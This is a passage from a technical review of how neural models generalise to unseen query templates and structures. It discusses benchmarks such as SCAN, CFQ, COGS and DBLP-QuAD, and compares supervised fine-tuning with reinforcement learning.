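A direct experiment gives stronger evidence than the predictions. Bogin and colleagues built splits that withhold a local structure together with everything similar to it. On the generated version of Overnight, average exact match was 54% on ordinary template splits and 8% on the splits they built. On COVR, the corresponding averages were 95% and 20%. When half of the similar structures stayed in training, the averages rose to 39% on Overnight and 93% on COVR. Results varied a lot from split to split, but the differences between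 the averages are very large. Two template-held-out splits of the same dataset can therefore give very different scores, depending on which local structures they remove.

Errors often begin at the unfamiliar piece, though much of the failure has some other cause. In one COVR question, the correct query has `exists` directly under `or`, a pair that does not occur in training. All four models wrote everything before `exists` correctly, then made different errors. Among errors on queries with an unseen pair, the first wrong token completed one in 77% of cases on COVR and in 28% to 45% on the other datasets. Shaw and colleagues found something similar on the GeoQuery split that makes the combinations of atoms as unfamiliar as possible. In 26% of T5-Base's errors there, the first mistake came at a symbol that had never followed the previous two in training.

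Unseen atoms account for only about a tenth of T5-Base's drop in accuracy from Spider's random split to its template split, assuming that the questions whose queries contain them are otherwise as difficult as the rest. On the template split, the model got 53.9% of the questions right if their query contained an atom absent from training, and 61.6% of the rest. If it had done as well on all the questions as on the second group, its overall score would have been 2.3 points higher, compared with a full drop of 22.7 points.

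The input lists the database's tables and columns, so the model can copy a name it has never written before. An unseen operator such as `MIN` does not appear in that list. This may be why Gemma 2 failed completely on `CASE` and ranking functions, while T5-Base lost only a few points on new columns.

Statistics about a whole split are less useful for predicting accuracy than measures of individual queries. Shaw and colleagues measured how much the combinations of atoms differ between training and test, on a scale from 0 to 1. On GeoQuery, this divergence rises from 0.07 for the template split to 0.19 for the split with the most unfamiliar combinations, and T5-Base's accuracy falls from 87% to 54%. On Spider, divergence rises from 0.08 to 0.18, but accuracy stays at about 60%. Bogin and colleagues compared divergence with the easiness score, which is based on individual queries, across whole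 splits. The easiness score's correlation with accuracy reached 0.79 on COVR and 0.91 on Overnight, compared with 0.36 and 0.60 for divergence.

### New wording and new structure

Two studies from outside query generation seem to support the hypothesis that models perform only slightly worse when just the wording is new, but much worse when the structure of the output is new.

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) trained a network to find facts in sentences by answering questions. For a person's occupation, the question might be "What did Steve Jobs do for a living?" or "What is Steve Jobs's job?" They had about ten such wordings for each of 120 relations and withheld one per relation from training. On the withheld wordings, the network scored an F1 of 83.1. When they rephrased the same test questions with wordings seen in training,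 it scored 86.6, only 3.5 points higher. On relations absent from training, the same kind of network scored 39.6.

Rodriguez and colleagues had four English templates for each of twelve kinds of certificate. When they trained on three and withheld the fourth, in rotation, the share of sound explanations fell from 90.0% to 82.4%. This is a much milder test than withholding a query template, because all twelve kinds of certificate were still in the training data. An explanation in one of the three familiar wordings can also still count as sound, since a second network reconstructs the certificate from the explanation and a program then compares the facts.

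Results on artificial data are similar. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) distinguishes known words in new roles from new sentence structures. A word has a new role if, for example, "hedgehog" appears as an object after training only on "hedgehog" as a subject. Many neural architectures could handle new roles, but new structures required parsers designed around sentence structure.

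Query generation results don't always follow the rule, however. Gemma 2 lost about 50 points and T5-small about 60 from new wording alone, while T5-Base lost only 4 points from new templates on GeoQuery. *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* lists a similar drop for a span-based parser with a lexicon, from 86.1% to 82.2%.

It helps to compare different kinds of novelty within one system, because the model and training method then stay the same.

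| System | Familiar questions | New names | New wording | New relation or SQL construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, F1 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 39.6 |
| Vasu and Mangannavar, correct results (%) | 95.2 | 89.6 | 45.1 | 19.5 |

(Levy and colleagues tested new names on a separate division of the data, so 89.4 does not mean that new names made the task easier.)

The order fits the hypothesis in both rows, but new wording lowers the score by 3.5 points in one and 50 in the other. The variety of wordings in training probably explains much of the difference. When Levy and colleagues trained with one wording per relation instead of several, F1 on new names fell from 89.4 to 75.8. T5-small's training questions also had little variety, because they kept close to a few dozen templates.

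Gemma 2's training questions varied only in certain ways. They included many synonyms, and swapping in synonyms at test time did not lower its accuracy. But double negations and comparative phrasings lowered it to zero, and slang lowered it to 12%. New wording causes little loss of accuracy if training contained similar variation, much as new templates cause little loss if training contained similar local structures.

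The last column of the table doesn't isolate new structure either. Levy and colleagues' network always outputs a few words from the sentence, so its 47-point loss comes from new relations, not a change in the form of the output. Gemma 2 wrote longer chains of familiar filters without error, although those queries were new as a whole. The order may also reverse, as it did for Phi-4 on the six withheld templates of LC-QuAD 2.0.

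The hypothesis holds as a rough ordering within some systems but fails as a general rule. The Academic dataset is perhaps the clearest counterexample. Every test template in its query split is unseen, yet the copying model wrote 74% of the test queries exactly right.

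## Controlled experiments with artificial languages

In a real dataset, withholding a template usually withholds other things too, such as a phrasing or a rarely used column, and nobody can fully check what a pretrained model has been trained on. Artificial languages avoid both problems. The experimenter writes the grammar, generates every sentence with its correct output, and trains a model from scratch. The experimenter can therefore ensure, for example, that a particular word appears in training only on its own.

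The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2020. Several produced scores near zero, and later work has changed how researchers interpret them.

### A new word in a known pattern

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words and the outputs use six actions. One item is:

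```
jump opposite left and walk thrice
LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

They trained recurrent networks and counted an output as correct only if the whole sequence was right.

| Training data | Test items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Random 4% of commands | Other commands | about 93 |
| Random 1% of commands | Other commands | about 5 |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8 |
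| "turn left" only on its own, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
| "jump" only on its own, plus all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |
| The same, plus 8 longer commands with "jump" | Other longer commands with "jump" | 38.3 |
| The same, plus 32 longer commands with "jump" | Other longer commands with "jump" | 88.4 |

The random splits were easier than they look. Most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". When the network trained on a random 2% of the commands, every shorter command in the test set also occurred in training, eight times on average. The network mostly had to join halves it had already seen, yet it got only 54% of the test commands right.

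The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more informative. The action LTURN appears throughout the training data, because commands like "walk left" produce it too. JUMP appears only in the output for "jump", a word that was common (about 10% of the training presentations) but always occurred alone. The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while its representation of "jump" wasn't close to that of any other command.

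Whether this is a template-held-out test depends on the masking rule. If the rule replaces action words with a slot, "jump twice" has the same template as "walk twice", which is in the training data. In that case, SCAN's most famous result is a failure to put a word into a familiar template, and is weak evidence about unseen templates. The last two rows also show that a few dozen examples of "jump" combined with other words fixed most of the failure.

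*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni revised the test in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which withholds combinations such as "jump around right" from training but includes their words in other combinations. Recurrent networks generalised considerably better on this version, but still not fully. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors were unsystematic, so they hadn't fully mastered the rules either. Several specialised models have since raised the scores further.

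### Known atoms in unfamiliar combinations

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a measure of how new a test set's combinations are. They used 443 rules to generate Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which has 239,357 questions with SPARQL queries. With names replaced by placeholders, one item is:

```
Did M0 executive produce M1
SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced M1 }
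```

An item's atoms are the rules that generated it, and its compounds are the combinations of those rules. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets use the same atoms equally often, but in different compounds.

Keysers and colleagues compare the frequencies $p_k$ in training with the frequencies $q_k$ in the test set:

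$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence $D$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For atoms, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so any difference in frequency increases $D$. For compounds, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so $D$ depends mainly on whether the test compounds occur in training at all. If every test question used one compound that made up 10% of the training data, the divergence would be $1 - 0.1^{0.1} = 0.21$ with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $1 - 0.1^{0.5} = 0.68$ with $\alpha = 0.5$.

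A program then builds the split one question at a time, choosing each so that both divergences stay close to their targets. In the hardest splits, atom divergence is at most 0.02 and compound divergence is about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues divided SCAN the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three such splits.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
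|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

These are not template-held-out splits, although people often cite them as such. Keysers and colleagues also built a template-held-out split for CFQ, masking both entities and relations, but its compound divergence was only 0.008. CFQ has 34,921 query patterns, so the templates left in training still contain nearly every small combination of rules.

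Even in the random split, about 27% of the query templates in the test set do not occur in training. The networks got less than 3% of the test questions wrong, too few errors for them to have failed on most of those templates. In CFQ, then, a new template is easy when its pieces have already occurred together, which agrees with what Bogin and colleagues found about local structures.

Over a series of CFQ splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. Accuracy still varied among the three hardest splits, which have nearly the same divergence. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them, so they must have averaged around 10% on the other two.

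Many of the wrong queries were incomplete. The best network's query for the question of which spouse of a film producer had executive-produced and edited three given films left out the executive-producing condition. Between 43% and 49% of all outputs on that split omitted some clause, so exact-match scoring counted a fair amount of partial transfer as failure.

Later studies have continued to use CFQ. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the link between divergence and accuracy also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) turned the dataset into a yes/no task, which was too easy unless the negative examples included incorrect queries produced by trained models. Researchers have also applied the divergence measure to ordinary text-to-SQL data, but it did not predict accuracy on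 Spider.

### New questions about familiar images

CLEVR is a dataset of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with generated questions about them. Models answer 97% to 99% of its test questions correctly. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) adds seven question templates for the same pictures, using only constructions already in CLEVR.

For example, some CLEVR questions identify an object by a property it shares with another ("another cube that is the same size as the brown cube"), and others are about whether two objects match, but none identify one of the objects to be matched by a shared property. One CLOSURE question identifies a rubber object as being the same size as the grey cylinder, then asks whether it is the same colour as a small shiny block. Other CLOSURE templates use a shared property within an "or", as in a question about the number of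 "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object".

All the existing models that Bahdanau and colleagues tested often did poorly on these questions. Some of the models first translate the question into a small program, much as a text-to-SQL model writes a query, and these translations were less accurate on the new templates. In neural module networks, a small trained network carries out each step of the program, and those networks often gave wrong answers even with the correct program.

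As with the transformers that Pruthi and colleagues trained, the second failure has no counterpart in query generation, where the database does the executing.

Bahdanau and colleagues designed modules that recombined much better. They also released 36 training questions for each template, so CLOSURE can measure both how well a model handles new templates without any examples and how quickly it adapts to them.

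### How much of the failure comes from the output format

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to ordinary English. Their dataset pairs sentences with logical forms:

```
A cat smiled
cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)
```

Here `x_1` is the cat and `x_2` is the act of smiling. The number in each variable is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples with 21 deliberate gaps, each tested with 1,000 sentences. Small networks trained from scratch scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences and 16% to 35% on the gaps. The standard deviation across runs that differed only in their random seed was 6 to 8 points.

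In 18 of the 21 cases, a known word or verb appears in a new role. For instance, "shark" occurs in training only as an isolated word, and the test sentence is "A shark examined the child." *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* describes such cases as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three need a new structure, so they are the closest to a template-held-out test:

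- Training has phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test has them as subjects: "The cake on the table burned."
- Clauses nest more deeply than in training ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced").
- Phrases of place nest more deeply ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor").

Scores on COGS as a whole have risen a great deal. Better position encodings and longer training alone took Transformers from 35% to 81%. But Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list published results that show where the gains came from (in percent):

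| Pretrained model | 18 word and verb cases | "Cake on the table" as subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper phrases | All 21 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 91 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 79 |
| T5 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 83 |
| A specialised model, tuned on samples of the withheld cases | 99 | 0 | 25 | 35 | 88 |

A model that solved all 18 word and verb cases and nothing else would score 86%, so the overall score is almost useless for judging whether a model can handle new structures.

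Wu and colleagues dispute that the zeros show these models can't interpret simple English sentences. They point out that the same meaning can be written in many ways, and that renaming the variables in a logical form doesn't change its meaning. COGS still requires the exact string, including the variable numbers. They trained small recurrent networks and Transformers from scratch, made changes that preserve the meanings, and found three separate problems.

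Every variable begins with `x _`, so after a comma the model nearly always has to write `x` and only rarely a name like Emma. Deleting these two redundant symbols raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% when an isolated name becomes an object, and from 74% to 92% when a name moves from subject to object. Accuracy improved little in the three structural cases.

Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, and longer sentences need higher numbers for their variables. If the highest number in training is 47, then 48 never occurs there, and the model's representation of it is still random at test time. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences into longer ones, which adds high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 such examples, both kinds of network did far better on deep nesting than the best published results.

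**Numbers tied to a role.** Objects come late in a sentence, so phrases like "on the plate" always go with fairly high numbers in training. When the phrase belongs to the subject, it needs low ones. The original networks never wrote the phrase's term in the right place. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Training data | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
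| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| New phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", as subjects and objects | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| The same, labelled like "on the plate" in the logical form | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Some rows support the objection better than others. Moving objects and inserting "um" shifts the numbers but gives the model no subjects with a phrase attached, and scores stay at about 20% or below. The last two rows add such subjects, and in the final row the training data also contain the same kind of logical form that the test requires, with a different phrase inside it. Much of the rise to 80% or more may come from training on the kind of subject that the test was supposed to hold out.

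The notation explains why the score was exactly zero and most of the failure on deep nesting, but much of the difficulty with phrases attached to the subject seems real. Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, ReCOGS, supports this. It removes the redundant symbols, includes the longer sentences, the moved objects and the "um"s, replaces position numbers with random ones, and accepts any consistent renaming of variables. Both networks still score near 100% on ordinary test sentences, but on phrases attached to the subject, the recurrent network averages 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

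The position numbers in the old notation had also helped the networks. When Wu and colleagues put them back into ReCOGS, both networks improved significantly, because they could use word order to keep track of which variable was which. An earlier notation without variables had produced much higher scores, but Wu and colleagues found that it changes some meanings. For example, its representation of "A zebra needs to walk" could mean that one zebra needs another zebra to walk.

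The fairness objection applies here too, because a learner that has only seen "on the plate" after objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take such phrases. Wu and colleagues accept this but still consider the test worthwhile.

SQL and SPARQL have similar arbitrary details, such as table aliases, variable names and the order of conditions. Execution accuracy doesn't penalise harmless differences in the output, but it also doesn't remove the effect of a notation that made the pattern harder to learn.

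### When training finds the wrong solution

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) replace language with sequences of 50 tokens. A "fact" is a pair of tokens, a source and a target. A "template" is a rule for generating filler tokens, together with two positions for the fact's tokens. For example, a template might put the source at position 8 and the target at position 40, with filler everywhere else. The model reads the first half of a sequence and has to complete the second half, including the correct target.

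The researchers used 100 facts and 10 templates and withheld some pairings, so each fact appeared in training with only some of the templates. Every fact and every template still occurred about equally often. This separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the experiments on Advising could not do.

The small Transformers eventually reached perfect recall on the fact-template pairings in the training data, however many templates each fact had appeared with. On withheld pairings, recall was very poor if each fact had appeared with only one or two templates and the templates put facts in different positions. Low template variety reduced recall much less if all templates used the same positions. With high variety, the models generalised in every setup but needed more training. After 3,000 training steps, an intermediate level of variety gave the best recall, but the high-variety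 models had caught up by 16,000 steps.

Models with one, four and ten layers all failed to recall facts at the lowest variety, so adding capacity did not solve the problem. To find the part of the model responsible, Behnia and colleagues took the layers that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors back into tokens, from a model trained on varied data. They froze these layers and trained the rest on data with the lowest variety. After 10,000 steps, factual recall was 89%, compared with 48% for a model trained normally. Transplanting only the input layer made recall worse (5%).

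Ahuja and Mansouri's proof left open whether training would end up at a bad solution that fits the data. In these experiments ordinary training did, although a good solution that fitted the same data was available to the same model. A one-layer model that started out perfect even lost accuracy when its training continued on low-variety data.

Withholding a pairing is closer to putting a known value into a known template than to withholding a template. But Behnia and colleagues also built new templates by combining one template's filler rule with another's positions. Variety had much the same effect there, but scores were lower, especially on the filler tokens.

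### Near and far programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, used a language of arithmetic formulas small enough to list completely. It contains about 7 million programs with up to six operations on a single number $x$. One might be:

$$x \sin(x) - e^{\cos(x)}$$

The model receives 1,000 inputs with a program's outputs and has to write a program that reproduces all the outputs. Any program that does so counts as correct, even if it looks different from the original.

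Voigt and colleagues placed every program on two maps. Programs are close together on the first map if their syntax trees share many small pieces, and on the second if their graphs have a similar shape. For each map, they trained small Transformers on programs from the inner 80% and tested the models on other programs from the same region and on programs from the outer 20%.

| What is new in the outer region | First attempt correct, inner region | First attempt correct, outer region | One of ten attempts correct, inner region | One of ten attempts correct, outer region |
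|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the program | 18.8 | 13.0 | 41.6 | 30.5 |
| Behaviour of the program | 13.1 | 13.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 |

New behaviour did not lower performance, but new structure lowered it by 5.8 percentage points on the first attempt, which is the relative drop of about 30% that the researchers report.

These programs contain no names or values to mask, and each occurs only once in the dataset, so every test program is an unseen template, including those in the inner region. The comparison measures how far a new template is from the known ones. Individual programs showed the same pattern. When a test set differed from the training distribution, the programs that the models solved were, on average, closer to their nearest training program than the ones they failed on.

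The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The dataset keeps different programs that compute the same function, so a model can sometimes solve a program with an unfamiliar structure by writing a familiar equivalent, which would make the drop look smaller. The task is also hard in itself, because the model has to work out a formula from numbers alone, so a score of 13% here cannot be used to estimate how often a model would translate a clearly worded question correctly.

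The choice of training data mattered more than the region. Models trained on a million programs chosen for varied behaviour got 30.5% of similar programs right, but only about 10% of programs chosen in other ways. Models trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure scored about 19% on all three test sets. Testing only on programs like the training data would have favoured the first set of models.

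Larger models did better throughout, but each further gain of the same size took several times as much computing power. The gap for new structures also widened as models grew from two layers to eight.

Near-zero scores still occur in recent work. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, gave a neural network examples of an operation on a sequence and asked for the result on a new sequence. After training on shifts of one to five places, it got 100% right on those and 0% on shifts of six to ten. After training on single operations, it got 13% right on combinations of operations. The training data for the second test included no examples of combined operations, and in both tests the network had to produce the result instead of writing a program for it.

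### From small networks to large pretrained models

These experiments can identify causes because they change one thing at a time. Scores on withheld items rose when researchers added 32 commands with "jump", added longer sentences without deeper nesting, or spread the same facts over more templates, all without changing the architecture. A near-zero score is therefore poor evidence that a type of network can't compose, unless the researchers have ruled out gaps in the training data and effects of notation. Such networks also don't reliably find the general rule by themselves, even when they could represent it.

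A test split cannot withhold "jump" from a large pretrained model, because the word appears in many sentences in its pretraining data. Wu and colleagues avoided pretraining for this reason. T5 and BART had certainly been trained on English sentences with subjects like "the cake on the table", yet they scored zero on such sentences in COGS. Their pretraining had not included the COGS notation, whereas pretraining data contain a great deal of SQL. This doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that pretraining should help more with unseen SQL templates than with unseen COGS structures.

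The tests are also harsher than ordinary use. COGS gives a model one example of "shark" as an isolated word, and the hardest CFQ splits were found by searching for unfamiliar combinations. A user's new question will usually be closer to the training data than these test questions are. But Voigt and colleagues suggest that similarity to the training data may explain many of the high scores of large models on programming benchmarks, because almost any benchmark problem resembles something in a training set the size of the internet.

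Kim and Linzen trained networks with about 10 million parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 9 million. A gap that widens between two layers and eight may or may not keep widening in models thousands of times larger. Voigt and colleagues also did not test models that reason step by step before writing the program, as current ones often do.

The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size. Behnia and colleagues' small model lost an ability after further training on data with little variety. Gemma-4-12B, a far larger model, also got worse at half-new questions when Li, Pourreza and colleagues fine-tuned it on a bank of approved queries.

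## Attempts to close the gap

Researchers have tried to narrow the template gap by changing the training method, the training data, the model size, and the information the model receives when it writes a query. Their results also help explain the gap. For example, if more varied data removes most of it, the architecture was not the main obstacle.

### Reference queries or query results

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference query token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own queries and training makes the successful ones more likely. Pfeifer and colleagues compared the two methods on DBLP-QuAD, which has 10,000 questions about computer science publications, each with a SPARQL query. About 19% of its 2,000 test questions use templates that don't occur in the training data.

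Both models started as Qwen3-1.7B. With each question, they received the identifiers of all the entities and relations that the correct query needs, along with names and short descriptions. The supervised model went once through the 7,000 training questions and their reference queries. The other model also went through the questions once, as follows:

1. The model writes four queries for a question.
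2. A program runs the queries and gives each one a reward. The largest part of the reward is the F1 score of the returned answers. Smaller parts depend on whether the query contains all the supplied identifiers, has the right format and is short enough.
3. The program compares each reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the four rewards, which gives the query's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
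4. Training makes queries with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

If one query earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0, the first has an advantage of 1.7 and the others have −0.6 each. The reward does not depend on the wording of the reference query, so a correct query earns it even if it looks nothing like the reference. Pfeifer and colleagues also tried a version that adds a reward for resembling the reference.

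The table gives exact match on returned answers, in percent. The first two columns are measured scores. The third comes from the mixture formula, which for the supervised model gives (69 − 0.19 × 40) / 0.81 = 76.

| Qwen3-1.7B | All test questions | Unseen templates | Seen templates (calculated) | Template gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| No training on the task, reasoning before it answers | 11 | 15 | 10 | −5 |
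| Supervised fine-tuning | 69 | 40 | 76 | 36 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 40 | 49 | 38 | −11 |
| Reinforcement learning, main version | 47 | 53 | 46 | −7 |
| Reinforcement learning, plus similarity to the reference | 44 | 48 | 43 | −5 |

The supervised model scores 30 points higher than the main reinforcement learning model on seen templates and 13 points lower on unseen ones. By the formula for the expected score in use, the supervised model is better until about 70% of questions need an unseen template.

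The withheld templates may be easier, so the negative gaps don't show that reinforcement learning works better on unfamiliar templates. The first two rows offer a rough check, because neither group of templates is more familiar to a model that wasn't trained on the task. With reasoning, that model also did slightly better on the withheld templates. If they are easier, the supervised model's 36-point gap understates how much performance it lost on unfamiliar templates.

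Pfeifer and colleagues read 100 wrong outputs from each method. The supervised model's errors were more often well-formed queries with a subtly wrong meaning, which fits the idea that it relied on training templates. The reinforcement learning model wrote more malformed queries and had particular trouble with questions that need a union of two conditions, getting 27% right compared with 56% for the supervised model.

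Training with a reward only for correct answers gave a score of 49% on unseen templates. Adding a reward for resembling the reference query lowered the main version's score from 53% to 48%. This could mean that imitating one form of a query makes a model less flexible, but the difference is only five points and each score comes from a single run.

Each configuration was run only once, and another run could come out differently because queries are sampled randomly during training. The 13-point advantage on unseen templates is large for about 380 questions, but many of them share a template, which makes the result less convincing. The withheld templates also come from the same dataset as the others, with the same schema and question-writing procedure.

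Supplying the identifiers removes one of the hardest parts of the task, as T5-small's results on LC-QuAD 2.0 showed. A system that had to find them itself would make many more errors, and either method's advantage could shrink or disappear.

The two models also differ in more than their training signal. Reinforcement learning changed all the model's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changed only small added modules called adapters. The model trained with reinforcement learning was prompted to reason before writing the query, whereas the supervised model learned to write the query directly. The experiment can't show which of these differences produced the result.

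### Does supervised training only memorise?

The same dispute has come up in research on other tasks. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a street navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trains with compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right". In both tasks, the prompt states the new rule.

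The researchers took a model that had already had some supervised training and trained it further with one method or the other, using equal computing power. The table gives the percentage success rate for the card game and the percentage accuracy per step for navigation, both under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
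| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Most of the contrast comes from the damage done by supervised training, since reinforcement learning added only three to four points in the card game. Reinforcement learning also needed an initial supervised stage. Without one, the base model gave long, unstructured answers that earned no useful reward, and every run failed. Starting from a model with too much supervised training didn't work either, because reinforcement learning could not undo the overfitting to the old rule.

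Lin, Sang and colleagues argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that the training prompts caused the collapse. The prompts always contained the same rule, so a model could ignore it and still get every training example right. They tested this with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed the moves, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

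Supervised models scored zero with the new names. Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompts but accepted only the old words as answers. A Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles in this "fake" version, so it could still play the game but did not follow the instructions.

They next varied the names in training, choosing four random words for each example, and also tried adding written reasoning to the training answers. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent, with the second column averaged over three sets of new names.

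| Training | Sokoban as trained | Sokoban, new names for moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game with five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Supervised, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 9 | 1 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 100 | 58 | 28 | 26 |
| Supervised, varied prompts and reasoning | 100 | 98 | 40 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning after brief supervised training | 90 | 67 | 10 | 22 |

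Varied prompts were enough to fix the failure on new names, but putting a new name in a known structure is closer to filling a slot than to writing a new template. The five-card game comes closest to an unseen template, because its answer is a formula with one more number and one more operator than any formula in training. Varied prompts alone did not help with it. Reasoning did, but no method exceeded 29% with the Qwen model. With a Llama model, reinforcement learning reached 37%, compared with 23% for the best supervised recipe.

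The reply supports supervised training less strongly than its title suggests. The reasoning came from a larger Qwen model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on each game. Lin and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its average score on the test conditions, and their reinforcement learning baseline was weak in places, with the Llama version solving only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles.

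Including reasoning in the training data doesn't guarantee generalisation either. He et al. compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on chains of insertions and deletions in data structures, with step-by-step solutions that a program had filled in from fixed patterns. The supervised model did well on problems of the sizes used in training but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better.

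A third group blames the formula that supervised training minimises. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the standard loss is

$$-\nabla \log p = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor $1/p$ is 2 for a token to which the model assigns a probability of 50% and 100 for one at 1%, so unlikely tokens in the reference answer can dominate training. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the factor. They report better results than standard supervised training on difficult mathematics, code and multimodal benchmarks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead filters the training examples, which narrows the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning for models that process images and text.

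On DBLP-QuAD, the supervised model's gap may come from imitating reference queries or from training on direct answers with little variety. Comparing it with a supervised model trained with reasoning and more templates would help distinguish the two explanations.

### More templates instead of more questions

The best evidence on variety comes from experiments that keep the amount of data constant. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) returned to SCAN, where networks trained on "jump" only on its own had failed on commands such as "jump twice". SCAN's training data uses only three other verbs in longer commands. Patel and colleagues added more, such as "swim" and "clap", but still included "jump" only on its own. They replaced some of the existing examples so that the training set did not grow.

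As the number of verbs increased, ordinary recurrent networks and Transformers approached perfect accuracy on the original test. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well after training on only 2,000 examples, less than a fifth the size of SCAN's original training set. The networks' internal representation of "jump" also moved closer to those of the other verbs, which could explain why they treated it the same way.

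The extra verbs helped only if they appeared in several commands. In one version, 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. The models struggled on this version even though it contained many verbs.

Another of their experiments shows that further training can easily remove the ability. They first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. The model did very poorly on "jump" if the second stage could change all the weights, but its accuracy was nearly perfect if that stage could change only the layers that turn words into vectors and vectors into output. Limiting which weights can change isn't always enough, however. In Pfeifer and colleagues' experiment, the model with the large template gap was the one in which only the adapters were trained.

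SCAN tests a new word in known patterns. Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, tested whether variety also helps with unseen templates. They used questions people had written about restaurants, hotels, books and other topics, with queries in ThingTalk, a language for virtual assistants. Their strict masking rule hides values, tables, properties, operators and functions, so "how many people are there" and "how many hotels are there" have the same template.

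The hand-written training set has 1,619 questions and only 33 templates. A grammar generated another 5.8 million examples with 251 templates, none of which appear in the template-held-out test. Oren and colleagues trained BART first on a sample of these examples and then on the hand-written questions.

A random sample mostly contains the commonest templates. To balance it, they first drew a template and then an example of that template. If a template makes up a share $p(T)$ of the pool, the chance of drawing it is

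$$q(T) = \frac{p(T)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{T'} p(T')^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a pool has two templates, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%. With $\alpha = 1$, the sample keeps these proportions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the proportions become 75% and 25%, and with $\alpha = 0$ the two templates are equally common.

The table gives exact match on queries in percent, averaged over repeated runs.

| Artificial examples | Random split | Template-held-out split |
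|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 20.1 |
| 5,000, random sample | 78.9 | 22.2 |
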